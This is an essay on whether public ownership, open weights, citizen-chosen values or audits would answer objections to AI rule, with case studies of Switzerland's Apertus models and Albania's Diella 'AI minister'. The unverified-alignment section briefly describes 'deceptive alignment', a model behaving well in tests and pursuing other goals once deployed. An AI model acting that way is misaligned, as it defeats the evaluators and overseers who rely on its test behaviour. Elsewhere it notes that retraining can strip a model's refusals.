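# Would publicly built, open or democratically trained AI answer the objections to AI rule?

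## The objections to AI rule and the remedies proposed

AI rule is an arrangement in which an artificial intelligence system makes binding political decisions, such as setting a tax rate or awarding a public contract. The term does not cover software that only advises, for example by drafting options for a minister who then decides. Automated systems already hold a lesser kind of power when they rank speech, filter job applicants and sort claims, which is why Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, holds that AI already governs. AI rule would go further by replacing the legislator or the official with an AI system.

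Much of the opposition to AI rule is based on what today's AI systems are like. Private companies build them, outsiders cannot see how they work, whoever runs them gains a great deal of power, and nobody can yet prove that they pursue the aims their builders intended. A public body could instead build the system, its developers could release it for anyone to inspect and copy, citizens could choose its values, and independent auditors could examine it publicly. If all of that happened, some objections would presumably lapse. Anyone who would still refuse to live under such a system objects to something other than how it was built.

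### Power, authority and legitimacy

A government that can fine and jail people has power over them, but whether they owe it obedience is a separate question. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing those commands, owing to the process that produced them. In his example, if a state's tax demand creates no moral duty to pay, the state lacks authority in that case. If it does wrong in jailing someone who refuses, it acts illegitimately. It may have enormous power throughout. An AI ruler with access to the tax office and the police would have power, and the dispute is about whether it could also have authority and legitimacy.

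"Legitimacy" has a second sense, and Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions keep conflating the two. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, a ruler is legitimate to the extent that people believe it is entitled to rule. In the normative sense, a ruler is legitimate only if it is entitled to rule, whatever people believe. These beliefs can be mistaken, just as people thought Volkswagen and Enron were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes where software decides, because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day and a computed answer looks objective even when it is not.

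Stone and Mittelstadt also complain that many authors treat fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency as if they could make a decision-maker legitimate. They separate three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it, and what for. Fairness and accuracy concern how they use it. Suppose a careful and successful investor has a friend who spends on impulse. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but this gives the investor no right to manage it.

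Stone and Mittelstadt discuss human power-holders, such as Northpointe, the firm whose COMPAS risk scores gave it influence over pretrial detention, but their distinctions also apply to a machine. An audit could show that an AI ruler governs accurately and even-handedly, and a poll could show that it is popular, and so legitimate in the sociological sense. Even together, these findings would not establish what entitles it to rule. Abiri deliberately uses the sociological sense, arguing that people resist even well-functioning systems when they do not recognise the systems' right to decide. That is a good reason to care whether people believe an AI has the right to rule, but their belief does not give it that right.

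Stone and Mittelstadt survey three things that might supply the entitlement: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. Consent works only if people know what they are agreeing to and could reasonably refuse, and a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use the risk score. Public reason requires political coercion to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens can understand and accept. It works better for constitutional basics than for details, because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how many harmless defendants a court may lock up to hold the dangerous ones. Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful, though cautiously, about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over a decision and so can work where people cannot agree. Much of the appeal of letting citizens choose an AI's values comes from the same idea.

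### Why knowing better does not make anyone boss

The main argument for AI rule is Plato's argument for philosopher-kings, with a machine in the philosopher's place. Its modern name is epistocracy, rule by those most likely to make correct decisions. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) lays it out in four steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. A small elite knows them.
3. If there are true answers, those who know them should rule.
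4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats reject one of the first two steps, holding either that political answers are a matter of personal preference or that knowledge of them is evenly spread. Estlund accepts both steps. He holds that if discrimination by sex is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and that some people are better than others at recognising such truths. This concession matters for AI because a defence of democracy that depended on nobody knowing better would weaken as AI improved.

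Estlund denies the third step, that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. Patients do well to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never consented to the government they live under, and expertise alone cannot make up for that. Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

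Estlund uses religion to show what is missing between knowledge and authority. If one faith were true and knowledge conferred authority, its adherents could rule everyone else, including people who mistakenly doubt that the faith is true. Their doubt seems to block the inference from knowledge to authority, even though they are wrong. Yet no justification will persuade everyone, and it would be odd to give a veto to people who think their race has a right to rule the others. Estlund therefore requires only that authority have a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views and leaves open what else should be disqualified. A qualified view may well be false, so even if the pope had reliable access to God's will, nobody could permissibly coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

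In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate about whether economists should have more say than other voters, Estlund adds that he need not share the doubts, as long as some reasonable citizens could have them. This is a demanding standard for an AI ruler. It would have to be wiser than the people it rules, and every reasonable citizen would have to be able to accept that it is.

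A coin toss also gives everyone an equal chance, but none of this favours deciding by one. Estlund argues that democracy has authority in the same way as a jury trial. A proper trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at identifying the guilty. He conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could be accepted from every qualified point of view as serving justice better. He was comparing wiser and less wise citizens, and *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to an AI ruler.

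Estlund's reply has critics. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), finds "because I know best" a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and suspects that general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The suspicion has some force, since the result depends so much on which points of view qualify. If refusing to believe in a demonstrably superior machine were enough to disqualify a person, the machine would pass the test of general acceptability. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees that expertise doesn't make anyone boss, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. His argument gives a reason to keep power from bad voters but leaves open who should have it instead, so it does little to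 support rule by a machine.

Estlund himself raises a doubt about his earlier reply in a later draft, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), which compares the right not to live under unequal rule with the right against paternalism. Parents may overrule small children because the gap in competence is so large, and he asks why a large enough gap should not also override the right to an equal say. He does not withdraw his reply, and holds only that democrats owe an answer. He also notes that the size of the gap is probably not all that matters. Someone more competent may not take over an adult's affairs unless that adult also falls below some threshold of competence. So even if an AI system were far more competent than every human politician, it would not follow that citizens are unfit to govern themselves.

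The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a rival account of authority, the "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, thinks this account leaves a little room for legitimate AI rule, but doubts that people could judge the record of a system far more capable than themselves. If the AI ruler were less capable, someone who accepted Raz's view could give published audits great weight. For Estlund, even a good record would not settle whether the AI had the right to rule.

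### Four objections

Each of the four common objections has a moral premise, a factual premise, and the conclusion that the AI system in question should not rule.

| Objection | Moral premise | Factual premise |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Rulers owe the people they coerce reasons that those people can understand and accept. | The people subject to the system cannot find out why it decides as it does. |
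| Developer control | The rules that bind a public should come from that public. | A private company chose the system's values. |
| Concentration of power | Nobody should hold political power that others cannot check. | A few people can direct or alter the system, and nobody else can stop or correct them. |
| Unverified alignment | Nobody should give binding power to an agent whose aims are unconfirmed. | Nobody has shown that the system pursues the aims intended for it. |

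Abiri distinguishes two reasons the opacity premise can be true. A company may keep the workings of its model as a trade secret, or the workings may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A law could end the secrecy, but the complexity is harder to deal with. Rost notes that current methods for looking inside large models pick out individual features without explaining decisions. Abiri thinks that everyday systems don't need to give a full account of each decision, and that published principles, short letters of reasons and a right to a second look can replace it. It is much less clear whether these substitutes would be enough for an AI ruler.

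The objection to developer control concerns who writes the rules that AI models follow. Companies already write "constitutions" for their models, lists of principles that shape what the models will and will not do, and people across the world are affected by them. Abiri compares this with Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. Such a board can improve how the company moderates speech, but that doesn't justify the company moderating so much of the world's speech.

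Concentration of power is a separate objection from developer control, though people often treat it as part of the same one. A company might write an AI's values and then lose all control of the system, while a parliament that wrote them might still leave one ministry in sole control. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) asserts that once AI governs, developers and operators hold the capacity to correct it, which is a claim about who can intervene now, regardless of who wrote the principles. The philosopher Philip Pettit provides a deeper version of the worry. He holds that people are unfree whenever someone *could* interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. By this standard, as Rost points out, a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would still dominate citizens who had no effective means of contesting its decisions.

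The alignment objection is about evidence, so its premise could hold even for a system with exactly the aims its builders intended, if nobody had been able to confirm those aims. Rost cites the possibility of "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well under evaluation and pursues other goals once in use. If that can happen, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears. Proof of alignment would not settle the other three objections, since a benevolent system could still be secret, privately written and controlled by a handful of people.

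### Training a language model, and where each remedy acts

The AI systems at the centre of current debate are mostly large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first.

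In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After very many repetitions, the model gives "Bern" a high probability after "The capital of Switzerland is". It also learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and many prejudices, since all of these help to predict text. It still has no settled way of answering a question, and can continue a crank's pamphlet as readily as a judge's opinion.

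Post-training makes the raw predictor behave in chosen ways. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) describes the two usual methods. In one, developers train the model on examples, such as helpful replies to users' questions. In the other, reinforcement learning, people or another computer system rate the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. A written constitution can serve as the standard for these ratings. Its principles then affect the model only through the weights. Apart from any instructions an operator adds at the time of use, the finished model contains no rulebook that an inspector could read.

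The remedies act at different points in this process. Under public ownership, a public institution picks the text, settles the principles and keeps the weights, though the training itself can be the same as in a company. This responds directly to the objection about developer control. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights after training, and anyone may download, run and alter the model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training record, so outsiders can study how the weights were produced. Supporters offer openness as a remedy for opacity and concentrated power, but several billion published numbers do not by themselves explain the reasons for a model's decisions.

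When citizens set a model's training values, they replace the people who would otherwise write the principles used in post-training. The citizens might answer a survey or sit in a citizens' assembly, a body chosen by lot to deliberate on a question. Their choices do not change the pretraining text or what the model absorbed from it. In a public audit, people other than the builders examine the model against stated criteria. This affects what everyone else knows about the model, without necessarily changing the model itself, so an audit is the natural response to unverified alignment and to some kinds of opacity.

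### When a remedy answers an objection

A remedy answers an objection if it makes the objection's factual premise false without strengthening another objection. A remedy could do more good than harm and still fail the second condition, which is needed because answering one objection can strengthen another. For example, a government that takes over a company's model ends the company's control of it, but may also gain a powerful tool for itself.

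Stone and Mittelstadt ask something similar when they consider whether the obstacles to consent are "in-principle or merely contingent". Rost divides the failures of AI government into those that are contingent, those that better institutions could fix, and those that call for new political theory. He puts incomprehensible reasoning and domination in the last group. But he is writing about a superintelligence that humans could never understand, so his conclusion may not hold for systems closer to today's.

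Passing the test shows only that one complaint against a ruler no longer applies. It does not give the ruler a right to rule, just as a clean criminal record does not make a person mayor. Estlund's question about the boss would still need a positive answer.

Two complaints show how the test works. The first is "a company chose its values". This is a claim about one system's history, and it would be false if a public body or a citizens' assembly had written the principles. One would still have to check that the change had not given excessive power to whoever convened the assembly. The second complaint is "we no longer decide". This is also a factual claim, but it describes AI rule itself, under which the machine makes the binding decisions. Publishing the weights or getting a favourable audit does not make it false. Giving citizens the final word on each decision would, but the AI would then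 be an adviser rather than a ruler. The only remedy with a real chance of answering this complaint under AI rule is to have citizens choose the values, and it works only if people who write the principles a machine applies can still claim to be deciding through it.

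## Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions

Apertus is a family of large language models that Swiss public institutions first released in September 2025. It is a rare large-scale example of public ownership, the remedy meant to address developers' control over AI. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) presents it as an alternative to corporate AI. It is used for modest tasks, such as translating documents for the canton of Ticino, and none of them amounts to AI rule. But its developers published an unusually full account of how they gave it values, including how much they relied on private companies' models.

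### Who built it and what they published

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time on its Alps supercomputer, and the ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, also funded the work. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, and other partners made smaller contributions.

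The first version came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe training it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They used only openly available text and removed pages from websites whose owners had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, including copies made before the request. They also filtered out personal information and toxic material, and changed the training method so that the model would rarely repeat long passages word for word.

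The developers of Apertus released its weights, including snapshots from different points in training, along with the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, the post-training data and the tests. The licence lets anyone use and alter all of it, including commercially. Apertus is therefore a fully open model, and outsiders can trace how it acquired its values.

### How Apertus got its values

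Post-training began with about four million example exchanges, of which only 226 concerned the principles Apertus was meant to follow. Most of the work on values came in the next stage, in which the developers scored many possible answers to each prompt and trained the model towards the higher-scoring ones. They thought ready-made scoring tools were good enough for most topics. On moral and political topics, they worried that such tools did not reflect what a particular population wanted, so they wrote their own principles.

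The result was the Swiss AI Charter, a text of a little over two pages with eleven articles. The researchers drew on what they saw as Switzerland's constitutional values, such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Some articles, such as those on accuracy and courtesy, would suit almost any chatbot. Others are more political. Article 7, for example, favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones and careful steps over abrupt change.

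After drafting the Charter, the researchers surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online survey platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Their figures cover the roughly 88% (about 143 people) who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article and rated how far AI chatbots should follow it, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3% excluding neutral answers, although the eleven separate rates they list average 96.4%. With neutral answers included, about 91% of answers were favourable.

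The developers then used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate controversial prompts from ordinary ones. It rated each prompt from 0 to 3 according to how much a good answer would depend on the answerer's ideology. In its instructions, a question about the capital of France counts as 0, and one about whether parents may withdraw children from parts of the curriculum counts as 3. Compared with 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, its sorting was right 73% of the time. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items, so some of its apparent errors were probably cases where people disagree about what is controversial. After adding prompts from two other collections, the developers had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones.

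Five models from Meta and Alibaba then wrote candidate answers, alongside an early version of Apertus. On controversial prompts, the developers told the companies' models to answer as characters from a library of 200,000 imaginary people, to get a range of outlooks. They also included a character based on the Charter.

To score the controversial answers, they gave Qwen3-32B the full Charter, a question and an answer, and told it to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it gave 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the score would be 7.4. Finally, Qwen3-32B compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them.

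For the ordinary prompts, the developers scored answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They did not use the Charter for this scoring. Skywork built the reward model on top of Meta's Llama 3.1.

Finally, an algorithm used the scores to adjust Apertus's weights, with a penalty for moving far from the early version. It compared each answer with ten that the early version had written to the same prompt. The answer's reward was the share of those ten that scored no higher than it did, so an answer that beat nine of them received 0.9. The reward depended only on an answer's rank, so Qwen3-32B's preferences between answers directly shaped Apertus's training.

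### What is left of the objection to developer control

No company wrote the Charter, so the factual premise of the developer-control objection, read literally, is false of Apertus. But the objection's moral premise was that the rules that bind a public should come from that public. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), a talk by one of the project's leaders, describes the Charter as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". That description is accurate, because researchers at public universities wrote the Charter and the public only answered questions about the finished text.

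Schlag complains in the same talk that a few people behind closed doors determine how AI models behave, and warns that whoever trains a model decides its values and what it refuses to do. In an earlier version of the talk, he calls the concentration of power in a few private companies "undemocratic". These are good arguments against leaving AI to companies, but they also apply to a public laboratory. Publishing the Charter let the public see what had been decided, but only a few people made the decisions.

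Private companies also kept a role in interpreting the Charter. Under one clause, Apertus should distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking sides in partisan disputes. People disagree about where that line falls on asylum or abortion, but scoring requires a decision. During Apertus's training, a company's model made that decision thousands of times, under instructions to give no reasons that anyone could review. A country that wrote its own constitution but sent every disputed case to a foreign company's lawyers would similarly have only partial control over what its constitution meant.

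The developers checked their judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers steadily worse, for example by adding false facts, contradictions and typing errors, and then testing whether the scores reflected the decline. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge can recognise a bad answer, but a poor test of whether it would give the higher score to the answer that Swiss citizens think fits the Charter better when both answers are well written and differ in their politics.

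This does not mean that Apertus has Alibaba's politics. The Charter's wording limits what a judge can sensibly reward, and another model might have given similar scores. Schlag says that several open-weight models did the judging, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues name only Qwen3-32B. Using several judges would make the result less dependent on any one company, but models from outside the public project would still be interpreting the Charter.

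The dependence is even greater for the ordinary prompts, which made up 84% of the total. Skywork's reward model scored all of them, and they must have included some controversial questions, given how often the sorting went wrong. All four models that the developers tried as sorters came from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

A public body could change all of this. It could pay panels of citizens to score answers or train its own model to judge them, and it could let the public write the principles, as an American experiment called Collective Constitutional AI did. The remaining objection therefore applies to how Apertus was made. Public ownership alone has weakened the objection but not removed it.

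### What agreement with the Charter shows

The survey was worth doing because the researchers would have had a strong reason to change an article if half of the respondents had rejected it. The sample was small and self-selected, but agreement was so high that a better sample would probably also have shown agreement.

A bigger problem is what respondents were agreeing to. They had to give one answer to each article as a whole, and the article on respectful communication contains nine clauses. They could not choose between rival principles or propose new ones. Few people are against accuracy, courtesy or preventing harm. Someone who wants to ban face veils and someone who thinks a ban would violate religious freedom can both agree that an AI should defend fundamental rights and stay out of partisan disputes, but they would disagree about what it should say about the ban. A ruler spends most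 of its time on details of this kind. Stone and Mittelstadt found the same difficulty with public reason.

A second survey task, which came closer to measuring priorities, asked respondents to rank the eleven articles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first by a wide margin, and the articles on collective decisions and on resolving conflicts between values near the bottom. People may be right to care more about facts when they use a chatbot. But if the same model were making law, it would often have to resolve conflicts between values, and would be following articles that respondents considered among the least important.

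The survey asked how a chatbot such as ChatGPT should behave. A person might accept these principles in a chatbot they can close and still refuse to let a machine that follows them set their taxes. The survey is therefore, at most, evidence that the Charter is legitimate in the sociological sense as a set of rules for a chatbot.

### Article 10 and the use of Apertus to rule

Article 10 of the Charter requires the AI to "ensure that ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans". It also bars the model from seeking power, and Article 7 adds that information from the model should not substitute for democratic processes. Of the respondents with an opinion, 96.7% agreed with Article 10, and respondents also ranked it among the more important articles.

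If a government wanted Apertus to make binding decisions, it could keep Article 10 and let officials confirm or reject the model's proposals, but Apertus would then be an adviser. Or it could delete Article 10 and retrain the model. The licence allows this, and it would be technically easy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that further training can undo a model's safeguards. But the government could then no longer cite the survey to support its AI ruler, because respondents had endorsed a Charter that keeps humans in charge.

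On a strained reading, the word "ultimate" might allow a model to make binding decisions as long as people could reverse them, much as a parliament can overrule an agency. Apertus could then award contracts or set fees subject to a human veto. The reading is strained because the article reserves decision-making authority, as well as control, for humans. Even if it is correct, it permits only limited AI rule, and people would have to understand the decisions well enough to know when to veto them.

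### Apertus 1.5 and Alpha Chat

The Swiss institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Public AI, which makes Apertus available outside Switzerland, explains in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the new version was made by training the old one further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Apertus 1.5 can take in images and, experimentally, speech, and it can optionally reason before answering.

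In their 2025 report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues promised to open the Charter to revision through a "democratized process" involving other institutions and communities. This matters for the objection about developer control because people outside the laboratory would help write the text. Neither Schlag's May 2026 talk nor Public AI's July announcement mentions such a revision, though the announcement does mention a new name, the Apertus Charter.

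Public AI also claims that version 1.5 follows the Charter more closely, but gives no figures. The technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), has a section on aligning the model with the Charter using a method called SDPO. For the first version, the developers used Qwen3-32B to generate risks, test questions and marking criteria from the Charter's article on harm. They describe the output as a "debug log" and do not endorse it. They also ran standard safety tests for social bias, toxic language and dangerous requests. A model could do well on all of these tests and still handle a divisive referendum in a way that violates Article 7.

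Other organisations have begun to build on Apertus. Current AI, an international partnership founded at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, wants to create a public alternative to commercial AI and is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. Contributors built it in seven weeks from open-source parts. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Alpha Chat avoids presenting itself as a person, shows users which tools it is using and lets them delete their data with one click.

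EPFL stresses that it does not operate Alpha Chat or manage its users' data. That division of labour is sensible for a chatbot, but it means that building a model publicly does not guarantee public control of the product. Anyone who runs a copy of Apertus can add their own instructions, and Swiss voters have no say over an organisation abroad that does so. If such a system governed people, they would need to know who ran it as well as who built it.

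### How far public models trail private ones

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the larger Apertus model with companies' open-weight models of similar size. The table shows its percentage scores next to those of two models that wrote answers used to train it.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
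| Mathematics (Hendrycks MATH) | 30.8 | 69.2 | 60.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 97.0 | 95.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 56.5 | 59.6 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 65.6 | 74.3 |

The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The Apertus team created the Swiss test, partly from naturalisation exams, and Meta's model still beat Apertus on it. Apertus did better than Meta's model at translating Romansh, Switzerland's least spoken national language.

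These scores are for the first version, and the two rivals were not the strongest private models even in 2025. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Federico Magnolfi, of the Swiss AI firm Artificialy, who estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one person's estimate, though his company uses Apertus and likes it. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, but another Artificialy employee told Ibrahim that it trails other open-weight models on tasks with several steps, and the Zurich agency Liip found that it still lags behind commercial models in keeping its answers to what its sources support.

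Some of the gap comes from money and computing power. Ibrahim reports that Apertus already takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, which has caused some debate. Some comes from the rules the developers accepted. When they removed post-training data with restrictive licences in an experiment on the smaller model, its average score across 13 tests fell from 0.443 to 0.417. In EPFL's official announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, Schlag says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but aims to be something organisations can trust and build on.

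That is a reasonable aim for a translation service, and Ticino's migration office has good reason to prefer a model it can run itself. The gap is a much bigger problem for the argument that AI should rule because it would make better decisions than people do. If competence gives a right to rule, the strongest system has the best claim, and at present the strongest systems belong to private companies. Avoiding private control by choosing the public model therefore means accepting a less competent ruler. Apertus's training shows the same tension on a smaller scale, since a public judge as weak as Apertus itself might have applied the Charter less reliably than Qwen3-32B.

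A supporter of AI rule could reply that a ruler only has to govern better than human politicians, and that a public model two years behind the private ones could meet that standard two years after they do. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the original argument, because competence alone would no longer determine which system should rule. Supporters would need another reason to choose this system over a better one. Falling behind could also be dangerous, because a tax authority that ran on a public model would face companies using stronger models to find loopholes in its decisions.

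The gap comes from differences in budgets, data and computing power, so it could close. Governments that don't want to wait could buy or take over a leading company's model. They would get its competence, but also the values the company trained into it.

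## Albania's AI minister and control by the state

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would take over public procurement, in which the state chooses the companies that build roads and supply hospitals. This would have been AI rule in one area of government. Unlike Apertus, which universities built, Diella comes from an agency that answers to the prime minister, so it is a harder test of whether state ownership answers the objections about developer control and concentrated power.

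### What the government announced and what Diella does

Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is one of the main obstacles. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would decide all tenders. Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible". He has called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult, and argued that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

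Diella already existed as a chatbot. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems, launched it in January 2025 to help people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that AKSHI used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Albanian Government, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

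There is no public evidence that Diella has ever awarded a contract. In DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the IT expert Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". The government's page about Diella lists easier access to services and digitising documents among its tasks, but does not mention procurement. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Rama's stated plan was for Diella eventually to help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, a much smaller role than making every decision. A month later, Pérez reported that the tender project was still in development. Rama told the United Nations on 25 September 2026 that he had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

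The case therefore cannot show whether an AI system awards contracts well. It does show who would have been in charge of one.

### Diella's legal standing

The government's website calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but its legal position is weaker than the title suggests. DW did not find it on the list of 16 cabinet members that the president approved. According to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025), a presidential decree instead gave Rama "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. DW reports that Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an algorithm cannot be accountable to citizens, as a minister has to be.

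The opposition objected as soon as the new parliament met, on 18 September 2025. Rama gave Diella the floor, and screens in the chamber showed the avatar reading a speech that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. The Democratic Party, the main opposition, said it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. A year later, Pérez mentioned the challenge but no ruling.

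Another legal case concerns Diella's face and voice, which belong to the actor Anila Bisha. Shehu (2026) explains in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha had agreed to a year's use of them for the e-Albania assistant and says nobody told her about the ministerial role. Her lawsuit seeks €1 million from the cabinet, AKSHI, Rama and the private company that helped produce the avatar. The government rejects her claim. Ta Nea reports that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead.

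### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

In December 2025 AKSHI's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest in an investigation by Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, Tirana Times (2025) reported. The prosecutors believe there was a criminal network at the top of the agency. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

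These remain allegations. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two company owners but had not yet indicted anyone. A court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders. On 26 August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times (2026).

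Even if every allegation is true, that would not show that Diella is corrupt. But the case exposes a gap in Rama's argument, because the people who choose a system's data, write its instructions and install its updates can take bribes even if the software cannot. They could make it overlook certain evidence of corruption, a possibility that the *New York Times* raised in January 2026, according to Alfapress. Outsiders would have struggled to notice. In the month after Diella's promotion, DW found that the government had disclosed nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it.

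### State ownership, government control and citizen control

State ownership does not always give the public control, though people who call for publicly owned AI often assume it does. The state usually owns the central bank, for example, but in many countries the law stops ministers from setting interest rates, and voters do not set them either.

A state *owns* an AI system if it has legal title to the software and machines, and it keeps that title when the government changes. The government of the day *controls* the system if ministers can change its instructions, replace its staff or switch it off. Citizens control it if they can decide what it is for and can have it corrected or stopped even when ministers object.

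Even state ownership is incomplete in Diella's case, because Albania runs the service with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. If OpenAI supplies the language model itself, a private company did the post-training and AKSHI can only add instructions. The objection to developer control would then still apply to a system that the state presents as its own minister. Apertus shows that a state can have more control over its model, though Apertus performs somewhat worse.

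The government has strong control over Diella. The decree makes Prime Minister Rama responsible for it, and Tirana Times notes that AKSHI is an office under his authority.

Electing the government gives Albanian citizens only weak control over Diella. Rama won the election of May 2025, although the opposition disputes the result. He presented the AI minister four months after the vote and, according to a commentary in European Western Balkans (2025), without any public debate. An Albanian who supports Rama's policy on Europe but opposes AI procurement also cannot express both opinions with a single vote.

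### Livermore on officials who can refuse

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore gives a deeper reason to worry about state AI. He thinks a liberal democracy needs subordinates to fail sometimes to carry out their superiors' wishes, though theories of organisation usually treat such failure as a problem. Officials raise objections, demand justifications and delay orders they think are wrong, and judges block some orders altogether. This friction slows government, but it also makes the state's power harder to abuse.

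He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. In an "algoarchy", the people who could have resisted an order are gone, and a few people at the top can direct the whole state unopposed. Keeping a human in the loop does not by itself prevent this. Livermore imagines masses of isolated workers in cubicles who click "approve" all day. A human formally approves each decision, but the workers have no colleagues to argue with and no realistic way to refuse.

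Developers already train language models to refuse some requests, and a state could train its AI system to refuse unlawful orders. This would help against a junior official who tried to misuse the system, but much less against the people who control its training, because they could remove the refusals. By contrast, a minister who wants to get past a stubborn civil servant has to persuade, move or sack that person, and other people may notice.

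Livermore thinks Albania's reliance on algorithms in procurement may be defensible, since corruption there is a recognised problem and comparing bids looks like a technical task. But he cautions that contracts can also be political. Local officials use them to respond to their communities and to form alliances that may challenge the governing coalition, and an algorithm meant to stop favouritism might stop this as well.

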